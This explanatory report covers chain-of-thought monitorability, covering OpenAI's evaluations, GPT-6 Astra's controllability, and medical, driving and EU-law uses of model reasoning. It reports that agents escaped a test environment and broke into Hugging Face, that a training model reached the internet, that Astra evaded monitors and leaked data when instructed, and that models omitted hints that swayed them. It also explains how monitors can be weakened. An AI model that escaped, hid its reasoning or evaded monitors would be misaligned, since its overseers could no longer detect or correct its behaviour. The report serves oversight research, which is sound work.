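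OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) defines monitorability as a monitor's ability to predict properties of interest about an agent's behavior. An agent is a model that carries out tasks, for example by running programs or using websites. The monitor is usually a second model, since agents write too much for people to read. Monitorability depends on the monitor as well as the agent, because a more capable monitor can infer more from the same chain of thought.

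### Why a chain might reveal a plan

Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and other researchers at AI companies and the UK government's AI Security Institute argued for this kind of oversight in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025). Their argument starts from the limit on serial depth. A model can't work out a complicated plan to misbehave in a single pass, just as it can't work out a long list of cup swaps, so some of the information it uses must be in the text.

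Korbak and colleagues expect models trained on human writing to keep to ordinary language, though they accept that a model could in principle write in a private code.

OpenAI also argues that reinforcement learning favors chains that help the model earn a reward for its final answer. If the developer never punishes what the chain contains, training doesn't directly favor a chain that looks innocent. But in Anthropic's experiment with rewards for following cues, the reward also depended only on the answer, and the model still rarely mentioned the cues, which it could follow without writing any steps. Both arguments apply much more to misbehavior that takes a lot of reasoning than to an influence that a model can act on in one pass.

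Reading models' reasoning has already been useful. In July 2026, OpenAI agents escaped from a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Understanding AI, much of what is known about the attack comes from the agents' chains of thought.

But *Chain of Thought Monitorability* also warns that this opportunity may be fragile, and recommends that developers consider how their decisions affect it. OpenAI describes several ways it could disappear. Limiting the length of the chain rewards models for writing less. A model may also get more reward if it avoids lines of reasoning that tend to lead to bad results, even when nobody grades the chain. Larger models do more computation for each token, so more of their reasoning can take place in the activations.

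The most direct risk is that grading the chain itself can teach a model to hide misbehavior. OpenAI has committed to not grading the chains of its frontier models. This protects the chains' value as evidence, but it seems to rule out methods like Hase and Potts's, which reward a chain for disclosing an influence on the answer.

### How OpenAI measures monitorability

OpenAI's set of 13 evaluations covers 24 environments and has three kinds of test:

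- **Intervention:** As in a hint test, the tester changes something, and the monitor has to say whether the change affected the answer.
- **Process:** The model solves a problem that has only a few possible solutions, which experts have listed. The monitor has to say which steps the model took.
- **Outcome property:** The tester can check something about the result, such as whether a program cheats to pass its tests. The monitor has to predict it from what the model wrote or did.

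*Monitoring Monitorability*, the full paper, defines the score, g-mean², as the share of positive cases the monitor catches multiplied by the share of negative cases it clears. Suppose a monitor reads 200 dosing chains, and the pharmacist's note influenced 50 of them. If it catches 40 of the 50 and clears 135 of the other 150, it scores 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72. A monitor that flags every chain scores 0, and one that flags each chain on a coin toss scores 0.25. The score is the square of Hase and Potts's G, so the two shouldn't be compared directly. As with VERITAS, if the influence is rare, a monitor can score well even when most of its flags are false alarms.

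OpenAI found that most frontier reasoning models of 2025 were fairly monitorable. Models that wrote longer chains tended to be easier to monitor. In almost every setting, a monitor that saw the chain did much better than one that saw only actions and final outputs, and it also benefited more from extra time to reason. The clearest exception was a test of whether models reveal that they are agreeing with a user to please the user, where monitorability was very low, which fits the hint-test results.

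Developers can therefore choose a small model that reasons for longer over a large model with a short chain. The small model can reach about the same capability and is easier to monitor. OpenAI calls the extra computation and any slight loss of capability a "monitorability tax". The size of this tax is uncertain because the comparison used only one training run per model size, and one model was well off the trend.

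Asking the model a follow-up question also gives the monitor more text to read. OpenAI kept the original chain in the conversation and asked questions such as "Did you do something sketchy?" This improved monitorability, particularly when the first chain was short. Most of the improvement came from the new chain that the model wrote before replying, and giving the monitor only the reply helped less. Because g-mean² penalizes false alarms, a model couldn't have produced this gain by admitting to everything.

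### What the scores depend on

Only some of these tests concern harmful behavior. An intervention test mostly shows whether a model discloses what influenced it, and a process test mostly shows whether it writes out its method. A model could do well on both and still reveal little while sabotaging a program.

Models are also hard to compare using intervention tests. The tests need questions on which the added hint clearly changes the answers, and those questions differ between models. Two models' scores on the same benchmark may therefore come from different questions. In its later tests, OpenAI left out a result if fewer than 10% of the questions showed a detectable effect.

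In a process test, a model may find a valid solution that the experts didn't list. The monitor then recognizes none of the listed methods, so the model appears less monitorable even though its chain describes the new method openly.

Outcome tests depend on correctly identifying misbehavior. OpenAI's impossible coding tasks set requirements that an honest program shouldn't be able to meet, so the test treats passing as cheating. But a capable model may find a program that is shorter or faster than the designers thought possible. If the limit is absurd, the model may also decide it is a typo, change it and say so. A monitor would be right to clear the first program and arguably right to clear the second, but it would lose points in either case.

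OpenAI found similar faults when it reviewed its own results. In a test of whether models ask for confirmation before they act, most of the missed cases came from disagreements between the monitor and the program that set the correct label. Models may also recognize that they are being tested. And as they misbehave less often in tests, there are fewer cases for measuring whether a monitor would notice misbehavior.

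In *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026) released most of the datasets, the code for the score and a new way to filter out questions where the results are mostly due to chance, so outside researchers can examine some of this.

### Whether models can control what they write

A chain of thought is weaker evidence if the model can control what appears in it. Controllability measures how often a model can change its chain when told to. For example, a tester might ask for the dose and tell the model not to use the word "maximum" in its chain. If a model can't keep a word out of its chain on request, it is probably bad at keeping a plan out of it.

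In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that’s good* reported results for 13 models on more than 13,000 tasks. Each task combined a benchmark problem with an instruction about the chain of thought, such as to use only lowercase letters or to add a certain word to every sentence. Current frontier models followed the instruction in 0.1% to 15.4% of their chains. The Decoder's *AI models can barely control their own reasoning* gives a top score of 36.1%, for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's range probably omits that model because it was a year old by then and no longer at the frontier.

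The models usually understood the instruction. According to The Decoder, GPT-5.2 was told to avoid the word "XOR", noticed that it had already used the word, and then used it four more times. The same models followed instructions about their final answers far more often, between 37.8% and 69.3% of the time.

Larger open models had somewhat more control, but longer reasoning and reinforcement learning both reduced it. In one 7-billion-parameter model trained on mathematics, controllability fell more than tenfold during training. Telling models that someone was monitoring them raised controllability by no more than four percentage points. OpenAI concluded that controllability was unlikely to be a major risk at the time, but said it did not know why the scores were low or whether they would stay low.

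### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) reports a large rise in controllability, which had previously been low. The UK AI Security Institute also tested the model, and the table includes its results.

| Measure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| Chains of 750 to 1,250 tokens that followed the instruction (OpenAI) | 16.1% | 60.9% |
| Chains that followed the instruction (UK institute) | 48% | 93% |
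| Length of mathematics problem solved without a chain (UK institute) | 3.6 minutes | 30.9 minutes |

GPT-5.5 Thinking, an earlier model, scored only 1.7% in OpenAI's test. OpenAI compared chains of similar length because short ones are easier to control. In one example, the three models had to alternate capital and small letters while they solved a physics problem. GPT-5.5 spent much of its chain on whether and how to follow the instruction, but failed to follow it. Astra followed it from the first word. All three models got the answer right.

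The last row of the table shows how long people take to solve competition problems that a model gets right half the time when it has to answer at once. The institute cautions that Astra's figure may be too high, because some of the problems may have been in its training data. If the increase is real, it weakens the argument from serial depth, because Astra can do much more before it has to write anything in the chain. OpenAI found that controllability rose along with this ability. That makes sense, since a model that doesn't need its chain to reach the answer can follow almost any instruction about what to write there.

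Astra was also harder to monitor than Sol. Across most chain lengths, monitors did worse with Astra, whether they read only the chain or also saw the model's actions. The chain-only monitor did worse mostly because Astra wrote shorter chains, some of them empty or nearly empty. In several environments, the gap largely closed when OpenAI compared long chains of equal length.

It didn't close in a test of health questions whose prompts included a patient's opinion. The opinion shifted Astra's answers, but the chain gave a seemingly independent reason for them, as the dosing chain does when it leaves out the pharmacist. Astra's final answers, however, cited the patient's opinion more often than Sol's did. A doctor who reads only the answer might therefore learn more about this influence than before, but the chain alone gives a monitor less evidence of it.

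A monitor given only actions and outputs did better with Astra than with Sol, though not always for reassuring reasons. In one environment, OpenAI had instructed both models to leak confidential figures. Astra's leak was easier to detect because Astra was worse at hiding it, but OpenAI did not find that Astra was any less intent on hiding it.

When OpenAI told Astra to evade its monitors, the model sometimes succeeded. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) stresses that the findings about evasion come largely from tests with such instructions, and that Astra violates safety restrictions less often than Sol does. OpenAI released the model on that basis. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a critical commentary, objects that part of the evidence for Astra's good behavior comes from reading its chains of thought. The objection is fair for those results but weaker for evaluations that check what the model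 did. OpenAI later added a note to the system card advising readers to consider the alignment results alongside the limits of monitoring.

Outsiders also see less of Astra's reasoning than OpenAI does. API users receive summaries of it, and the UK institute found that up to 80% of these were missing in long simulated cyberattacks. When the institute had access to the raw chains, it could generally follow them, but they were more compressed than those of earlier models and contained more phrases whose meaning was unclear.

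### The dispute over the cause

OpenAI said in the system card that it was still investigating. It was fairly confident that it had put no significant direct pressure on the chains of thought, and quite confident that architecture changes did not explain the rise in controllability. Korbak, who then worked at OpenAI and had co-written its March report, also attributed the fall in monitorability to a jump in intelligence.

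*Astra is hard to monitor* gives several reasons to doubt that greater capability fully explains the change. The change was larger than earlier trends suggested. In March, reinforcement learning had reduced controllability, but Astra's controllability rose during such training. Astra also uses recurrent depth, which lets a model do more computation before it writes a token. None of these reasons shows that the architecture caused the change. The reversal during training could equally have come from a change in the training itself.

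In September, OpenAI executive Jakub Pachocki responded to the concern about architecture, writing that the depth of computation in OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". Understanding AI explains that information therefore doesn't pass through dramatically more layers before each token than it did in GPT-4. This makes it hard to claim that Astra does most of its reasoning in hidden loops.

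However, it doesn't show that the effect is small. In He and colleagues' experiments, doubling the number of layers let small transformers follow nearly four times as many rearrangements without a chain of thought. Also, Pachocki's comparison is with GPT-4, while the fall in monitorability is relative to GPT-5.6 Sol. Training two otherwise identical models, one with loops and one without, would be a much better test.

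The argument became more public in October, after OpenAI dismissed Korbak, Wang and a third safety researcher, Mikita Balesni. In an open letter, the three wrote that frontier models were becoming harder to monitor, and that neither OpenAI nor its competitors should go ahead with developments that worsen this as long as companies rely on monitoring for safety. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, they had raised concerns inside the company about possible new architectures that could speed up progress but make models harder to understand or control. Those concerns are compatible with Korbak's view of Astra, because looping may have done little harm so far in modest amounts but could do much more in larger ones.

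OpenAI says that it dismissed the three researchers for violating its policies on sensitive information, not for raising safety concerns. The researchers dispute this, and Korbak believes that he was dismissed for his warnings about monitoring. The two sides are closer on the technical question. In its reply to the letter, which Financial Express reproduces in *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI agrees that preserving monitorability requires a commitment from the whole industry, including itself. Under the letter's proposal, companies would also hold back a design that made models both more capable and harder to monitor.

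A later OpenAI study, from November 2026, examined how training changed from GPT-5 to GPT-6 Astra. According to Inc. Russia, OpenAI linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and the wish to save computation, as well as to greater capability. This gives architecture a larger role than the system card did, though it doesn't strictly contradict the card, which ruled out architecture only as an explanation for controllability. It does undercut the view that models become less transparent simply because they become more intelligent. If design and saving computation also play a part, developers can make different choices about them.

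The study relied on two indirect signs of risk: how much a model can do without writing out its steps, and how well it can control its chain of thought. Neither shows that a model hides anything. A model that solves a problem without written steps may have nothing to conceal. Similarly, a model may be able to write its chain in capitals on request but never alter it for its own purposes. In some of OpenAI's tests, models with more control over their chains were no better at avoiding monitors.

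### What developers use besides the chain

OpenAI regards the model's alignment (its tendency to behave as intended) as the main protection and monitoring as an additional layer. For Astra, the monitor receives the model's chain of thought along with its actions and their results. OpenAI's tests suggest that a monitor can flag many highly destructive actions without the chain of thought, because the actions are incriminating enough.

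Subtler misbehavior is harder to judge from actions. If a model does badly on a safety test, its answers alone may not show whether it lacked the ability or failed on purpose. Similarly, a single dose of 4,200 mg looks like a mistake whatever produced it. The chain of thought has been the main source of evidence in such cases, and this is where losing it would matter most.

The company has since described a system with more layers. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, probes first check the model's activations for patterns. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript. If they find evidence of a serious problem, the system alerts a person.

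OpenAI replayed the recorded activity from the Hugging Face attack through this system, which raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents had escaped and more than 30 hours before they broke into Hugging Face. But OpenAI had expanded its monitoring after the attack, so it knew what kind of behavior the system had to catch. A case from September is better evidence. When a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error, the system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began to review the alert three minutes later. Both cases involved conspicuous actions, so they are weak evidence of how well the system would detect a model that failed a test on purpose.

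Activation probes don't depend on what the model writes, so they are the obvious candidate to replace some of the lost evidence. But Han and colleagues' experiments showed that both positive and negative probe results are hard to interpret. OpenAI is also studying "confessions", in which a model reports its own misbehavior, and training methods that would encourage monitorable chains of thought without teaching models to conceal things.

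OpenAI says in the system card that it is uncertain whether these efforts will succeed. It also says it won't accept further loss of monitorability beyond some limit unless it finds new ways to show that a model's good behavior carries over to unfamiliar situations. The card doesn't specify the limit, so outsiders can't yet tell how much further monitorability would have to fall before OpenAI held back a model.

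## Use in medicine, driving and decisions about people

A hospital, a carmaker or an employer that wants to rely on chains of thought needs to know whether they improve decisions, whether they are faithful, and whether they help people catch the system's errors. A good result on one doesn't guarantee the others. For example, a chain can raise doctors' average accuracy without making them better at rejecting bad advice.

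### Chains and clinical records

In *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested 95 models on 87 tasks in nine languages. The texts came from health records, case reports and online consultations, and the tasks included classifying diseases, extracting medical terms and events, and answering questions. Each model did every task twice, once told to return only the answer and once told to reason step by step first.

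With chain-of-thought prompting, 82 of the 95 models (86.3%) scored lower on average. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, DeepSeek-R1 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash 1.6. The 13 models that improved gained at most 2.2 points, and ten of them gained less than one point.

Weaker models lost the most, though some of their loss may come from formatting. Many of the tasks require output in an exact structure, and for one analysis the team kept only models whose chain-of-thought responses were valid more than 90% of the time, which suggests that others fell short of that. R1 probably reasons before it answers under either instruction, so its loss is better evidence about the effect of asking for visible steps than about the effect of reasoning.

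The loss also grew with the length of the chain, and formatting is a less obvious explanation for this. GPT-4o's relative loss rose from about 5% for its shortest chains to about 15% for its longest. Difficult records often have long chains, but scores for direct answers to the same records fell much less. The loss was smaller when the chain mentioned more of the medical concepts in the record. Chains that led to wrong answers contained more numbers, units and abbreviations for laboratory tests.

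This fits what Sprague and colleagues found outside medicine, where chains of thought helped mainly with calculation. A hospital might reasonably ask for a chain of thought to calculate a dose, and for a direct answer to find the patient's weight in a 30-page record.

### Whether medical explanations are faithful

In *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026), Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro on 100 questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam. The models gave up to five reasoning steps, each with an exact quotation from the question. The team then blanked out the quoted words for one step at a time and asked the question again. Only about 10% of the removals changed the answer.

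The team takes this as a sign that most steps did not drive the answers, but the test removes evidence from the question and lets the model write a new chain. It therefore can't show whether the model used the steps it wrote the first time. Medical questions also tend to contain several clues to the same diagnosis. One question describes a baby with Chediak-Higashi syndrome, who has repeated infections, pale skin, silver hair and unusual white blood cells. The other findings still point to that diagnosis without the silver hair, so a model could use the hair as its chain states and still give the same answer when that clue is removed.

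Afolabi and colleagues also report that removals improved answers more often than they harmed them, but their own figures show that accuracy fell for all three models. For ChatGPT, the figures imply that removals turned about a third of wrong answers right and only about 5% of right answers wrong. Because ChatGPT started with 92 right answers and eight wrong ones, the harmful changes still outnumbered the helpful ones, and its accuracy fell by two points.

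The hint test gave a much clearer result. When the team added a hint naming a wrong answer, such as "Hint: The correct answer is option B", ChatGPT followed it in 74% of cases, Claude in 80% and Gemini in 85%. Accuracy dropped by 65 to 74 points. Claude's explanations mentioned the hint about half the time, while those of the other two almost never did. A hint worded as a fact is close to an instruction, so these rates probably overstate how easily a colleague's tentative opinion would sway the models. The test examined only the explanations the models gave with their answers. Any hidden reasoning might have mentioned the hint more often, but a doctor would normally see only the explanation.

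Not every bias from the older experiments reappeared. Turpin and colleagues' models had often chosen the answer position that was correct in every worked example. After three examples in which B was correct, these newer models wrongly chose B in only 1% or 2% of cases.

*Walk the Talk?* (2025) used a better method than blanking out single clues. It measured how much each concept in a question, such as a symptom or the patient's age, affected the model's answer, and compared this with how much the explanations implied it mattered. A high score means the two match. Over 30 medical exam questions, with 50 responses to each, GPT-3.5 scored 0.50, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored lower. With so few questions the scores are imprecise, and the 90% interval for GPT-3.5 runs from 0.18 to 0.77. The GPT models did fairly well on demographic facts, because these seldom changed the answer and the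 explanations seldom relied on them. A hospital worried that a patient's sex was affecting its dosing model's answers could run the same comparison on that model.

### Whether doctors catch the errors

A doctor might still benefit from an unfaithful chain if it made mistakes easier to see. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* with 101 US radiologists. Each diagnosed 20 patients from a short description and at least one CT or MRI image, giving 2,020 assessments. The team randomly assigned the radiologists to work without a model or with one of three kinds of GPT-4 output, and did not correct its mistakes.

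| What the radiologist saw | GPT-4's own accuracy | Gain over no model (points) | Wrong diagnoses that radiologists followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 | 25.0% to 30.6% |
| Five possible diagnoses in order of likelihood | 65% for the top one | 2.5 | 63.3% to 80.0% |
| A chain of thought and a diagnosis | 80% | 12.2 | 30.4% |

The ranges in the last column depend on whether the text that accompanied the wrong diagnosis was correct. Only the gain from the chain was statistically significant, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 19.2 points. The chain beat the bare diagnosis by 7.2 points, but the interval for that difference runs from 0.3 to 14.2, so the true advantage could be very small.

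Spitzer and colleagues conclude that chains help doctors identify and correct a model's errors. This is true compared with a list of five diagnoses, which radiologists followed far too readily, but they accepted wrong advice about equally often whether they saw a chain or only the diagnosis. The evidence on errors is also limited, because GPT-4 was wrong on only four of the 20 cases when it wrote a chain.

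The chain's advantage over the bare diagnosis may have come from something other than radiologists checking the reasoning. GPT-4 got one more case right when it reasoned step by step, which could explain several of the 7.2 points. Radiologists were also more willing to accept a correct diagnosis with a faulty explanation when they saw a chain (94.0%) than when they didn't (81.2%), which looks more like persuasion than checking. This helped because GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists, so following it more often would tend to raise their accuracy. If the model were less accurate than the doctors, the same persuasion would lower their accuracy.

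The team's attempts to separate these effects gave conflicting results. In a regression that adjusted for whether GPT-4's diagnosis and explanation were correct, the odds of a correct diagnosis were still about 1.7 times as high with the chain as with the bare diagnosis. But when the team kept only the cases where GPT-4 was equally right or wrong in every format, the chain had no significant effect. The team points out that this comparison leaves out the cases where the format mattered most, but it is also the fairest test of the chain as an explanation.

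Doctors don't always follow a model that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through up to six written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it. The model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without access. The trial tested access to a model, not the effect of chains of thought, but it makes the radiologists' willingness to follow GPT-4 seem less inevitable.

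Patients are less able than doctors to judge the models' answers. Afolabi and colleagues had five physicians and ten laypeople rate the three models' answers to 30 medical questions from an internet forum. The physicians saw clear differences between the models in accuracy, completeness and potential harm. The laypeople rated all three models favorably and about equally.

### Reasons and trajectories in driving

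A driving model has to turn camera images into movement. NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025) describes a vision-language-action model, which takes in images and text and produces actions. It works in this order:

1. The model receives images from several cameras and a record of how the car has just been moving.
2. It writes a short reason for what to do next.
3. It writes tokens that represent a trajectory, the path the car should take over about six seconds.
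4. A separate decoder turns these into 64 points, each with a position and a heading, that the car can physically follow.

NVIDIA trained the model on what it calls Chain of Causation data. Each example links something visible in the scene to a specific driving decision, such as slowing for a pedestrian stepping off the curb. The company objected to earlier data sets that gave vague advice to "be cautious", cited irrelevant factors such as sunny weather, or explained a decision by events that had not happened yet.

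With reasoning, the model planned up to 12% more accurately in difficult situations than a version that produced only trajectories. In simulation, it left the road 35% less often and had 25% fewer close encounters. Training on examples of reasoning may also have taught the model what to look for, so these figures don't show that the car needs to write out its reasoning on every trip.

NVIDIA then used reinforcement learning to reward good reasons, good trajectories and agreement between the two. A developer can measure agreement by translating the trajectory into a maneuver, such as braking or turning left, and comparing it with the maneuver in the text. For example, text that reads "slow down for the pedestrian" disagrees with a path that accelerates. NVIDIA reports that this training raised agreement by 37% and the quality of the reasons, as rated by another model, by 45%. Some improvement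 in both was to be expected, since the training rewarded them directly.

Agreement is weaker than faithfulness because it concerns what the car does, not why. Suppose the car ahead brakes just as a pedestrian reaches the curb. The model writes that it is slowing down for the pedestrian, and the trajectory slows down. The two agree even if the model reacted only to the brake lights, in which case it might not slow down for a pedestrian with no car ahead. This can happen because the model can use the images as well as the written reason to produce the trajectory. Training with a reward for agreement may make the trajectory follow the text or make the text describe a trajectory the model has already chosen, since both earn the same reward.

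To tell these apart, a tester could remove the pedestrian from the images and leave the braking car, or change the written reason and keep the images. The second test raises a problem that the dosing question doesn't, because a safe car should still stop for the pedestrian if someone replaced the reason with "the road is clear". A model that depended entirely on its text would be easier to explain but more dangerous whenever the text missed something. A direct route from the images to the trajectory may therefore be worth having in driving, even though it makes the stated reason less faithful.

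A passenger can't use the chain to catch an error in time, since the model goes from images to trajectory in 99 milliseconds. A program could compare the stated reason with the trajectory at that speed, and *Alpamayo-R1* mentions such safety checks as one benefit of reasoning in text. A mismatch would be a good sign that something had gone wrong. But a stated reason could match the trajectory without having caused it, so investigators who read "slowing down for the pedestrian" after a crash would still have to test whether the model had responded to the pedestrian.

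### What the EU AI Act requires

The European Union's AI Act sets duties for AI systems it classifies as high-risk. Annex III lists sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and Annex I covers products that already fall under EU safety law, such as medical devices. The Act calls the company that develops a system the provider and the organization that uses it the deployer.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires that deployers be able to interpret a system's output and use it appropriately. The provider's instructions must be complete, correct and clear. They must state the system's accuracy, its known risks and, where applicable, its ability to provide information that helps explain its output. When appropriate, they must also state how well the system performs for particular groups of people.

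The European Commission's *Article 14* requires that the system be designed so people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, interpret its output correctly, override or stop it, and stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

The European Commission's *Article 86* gives people the right to an explanation when a deployer bases a decision on an Annex III system's output and the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them that they consider harmful. On request, the deployer must explain the system's role in the procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". The right covers most kinds of Annex III system, but applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it.

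In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus, changed when some of these duties begin.

| Article | Who benefits | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| 13 and 14, for Annex III uses | Deployers and their staff | 2 December 2027 |
| 13 and 14, for Annex I products | Deployers and their staff | 2 August 2028 |
| 86, for Annex III uses | People affected by a decision | 2 August 2026, by the wording of the Act |

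The rules apply to a system already in use before the relevant date in 2027 or 2028 only if its design changes significantly afterwards. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, whether or not the design changes.

According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 113*, the Act applies from 2 August 2026 apart from listed exceptions, which don't include the chapter containing Article 86, the right to an explanation. But that right depends on a system being high-risk, and the rules for deciding that don't apply until December 2027. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* doesn't mention Article 86 under either date. A rejected job applicant who asked for an explanation in late 2026 could therefore face a dispute about whether the right was usable yet.

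### Whether a chain would meet these duties

None of the three articles mentions chains of thought, so what follows is interpretation.

A chain can't replace the instructions that Article 13 requires, because those instructions describe the system and a chain concerns only one case. But a provider may present the chain as a way to interpret the output. If it does, complete and correct instructions should include how often the chain leaves out factors that changed the answer, which the provider can estimate with hint tests. Results for particular groups may be even more useful. For example, if a dosing model fails to apply the maximum dose more often for men, separate error rates for men and women would show it, but even many individual chains might not.

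Under Article 14, the chain of thought could count as one of the tools that help staff interpret the output. Whether it supports oversight has to be tested, and the results of the radiology experiment are discouraging. Radiologists followed about three in ten of GPT-4's wrong diagnoses when they had a chain to read, about the same share as without one. The article requires only that staff can remain aware of automation bias, and people who are aware of it can still find a fluent argument convincing. A deployer would do better to test oversight by giving staff cases with known errors and counting how many they catch.

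Article 86 is the hardest to satisfy with a chain alone. A chain doesn't describe the system's role, such as whether a recruiter read the recommendation or a program rejected everyone below a certain score. It may also misstate the main elements of the decision. An applicant who received a chain from Macar and colleagues' resume experiment could dispute a remark about being overqualified, but couldn't know whether the remark appeared more often for people with similar names.

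On one reading, a chain of thought could be enough, because the deployer must explain its own decision, not the model's. If a recruiter checks each step against the application, finds the reasons sound and rejects the applicant because of them, those reasons are the main elements of the recruiter's decision, however the model arrived at its answer. But if the recruiter approves whatever the model recommends, the model's computation determines the decision, and passing on the chain could give the applicant a false account of it.

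*Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a paper by the European consumer organization BEUC, argues that explanations under Article 86 must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. This is an advocate's reading, but under it a plausible chain of thought would not be enough if it omitted what decided the case. An opinion piece from AlgoSoc predicts that Article 86 will have limited practical effect because it covers only high-risk systems and EU data protection law already contains a similar right.

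### Uses that don't depend on faithfulness

A reader can check the steps as an argument, as with the arithmetic in the dosing chain. This works when the reader can verify every premise independently and knows what a complete argument must contain. The model's chain doesn't indicate when it has left out a maximum dose, and a patient may not know to look for one, though a pharmacist would.

The chain can also help a reader decide what to verify. If each step must include an exact quotation, as Afolabi and colleagues required, a program can confirm that the words are in the record. Numbers, units and laboratory abbreviations are a sensible place to start, since Wu and colleagues found more of them in chains that ended in wrong answers. A program could also find some omissions by listing medical concepts that are in the record but not in the chain. It would list the pharmacist's note only if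 the search included staff comments.

A hospital can use some signals of uncertainty without believing the chain. It can refer cases where sampled answers disagree, within the limits of any agreement threshold, or where the chain is unusually long. *Medical reasoning in LLMs* found that the length of DeepSeek-R1's chains was strongly linked to whether its answers were correct, and suggests treating longer chains as a sign of lower certainty. It also suggests rerunning long attempts with a note that the earlier reasoning was probably wrong. This is risky because the note is itself a hint, and models that follow a wrong hint three times out of four may abandon correct answers too. Referring the case to a pharmacist avoids this risk.

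These uses fail when someone needs to know why the system made its decision. If a hospital has given a patient 4,200 mg, the chain alone may not show whether the pharmacist's note led to that dose. The hospital could find out by comparing the model's doses with and without the note in the prompt, but only if it had kept the whole prompt and the exact version of the model.
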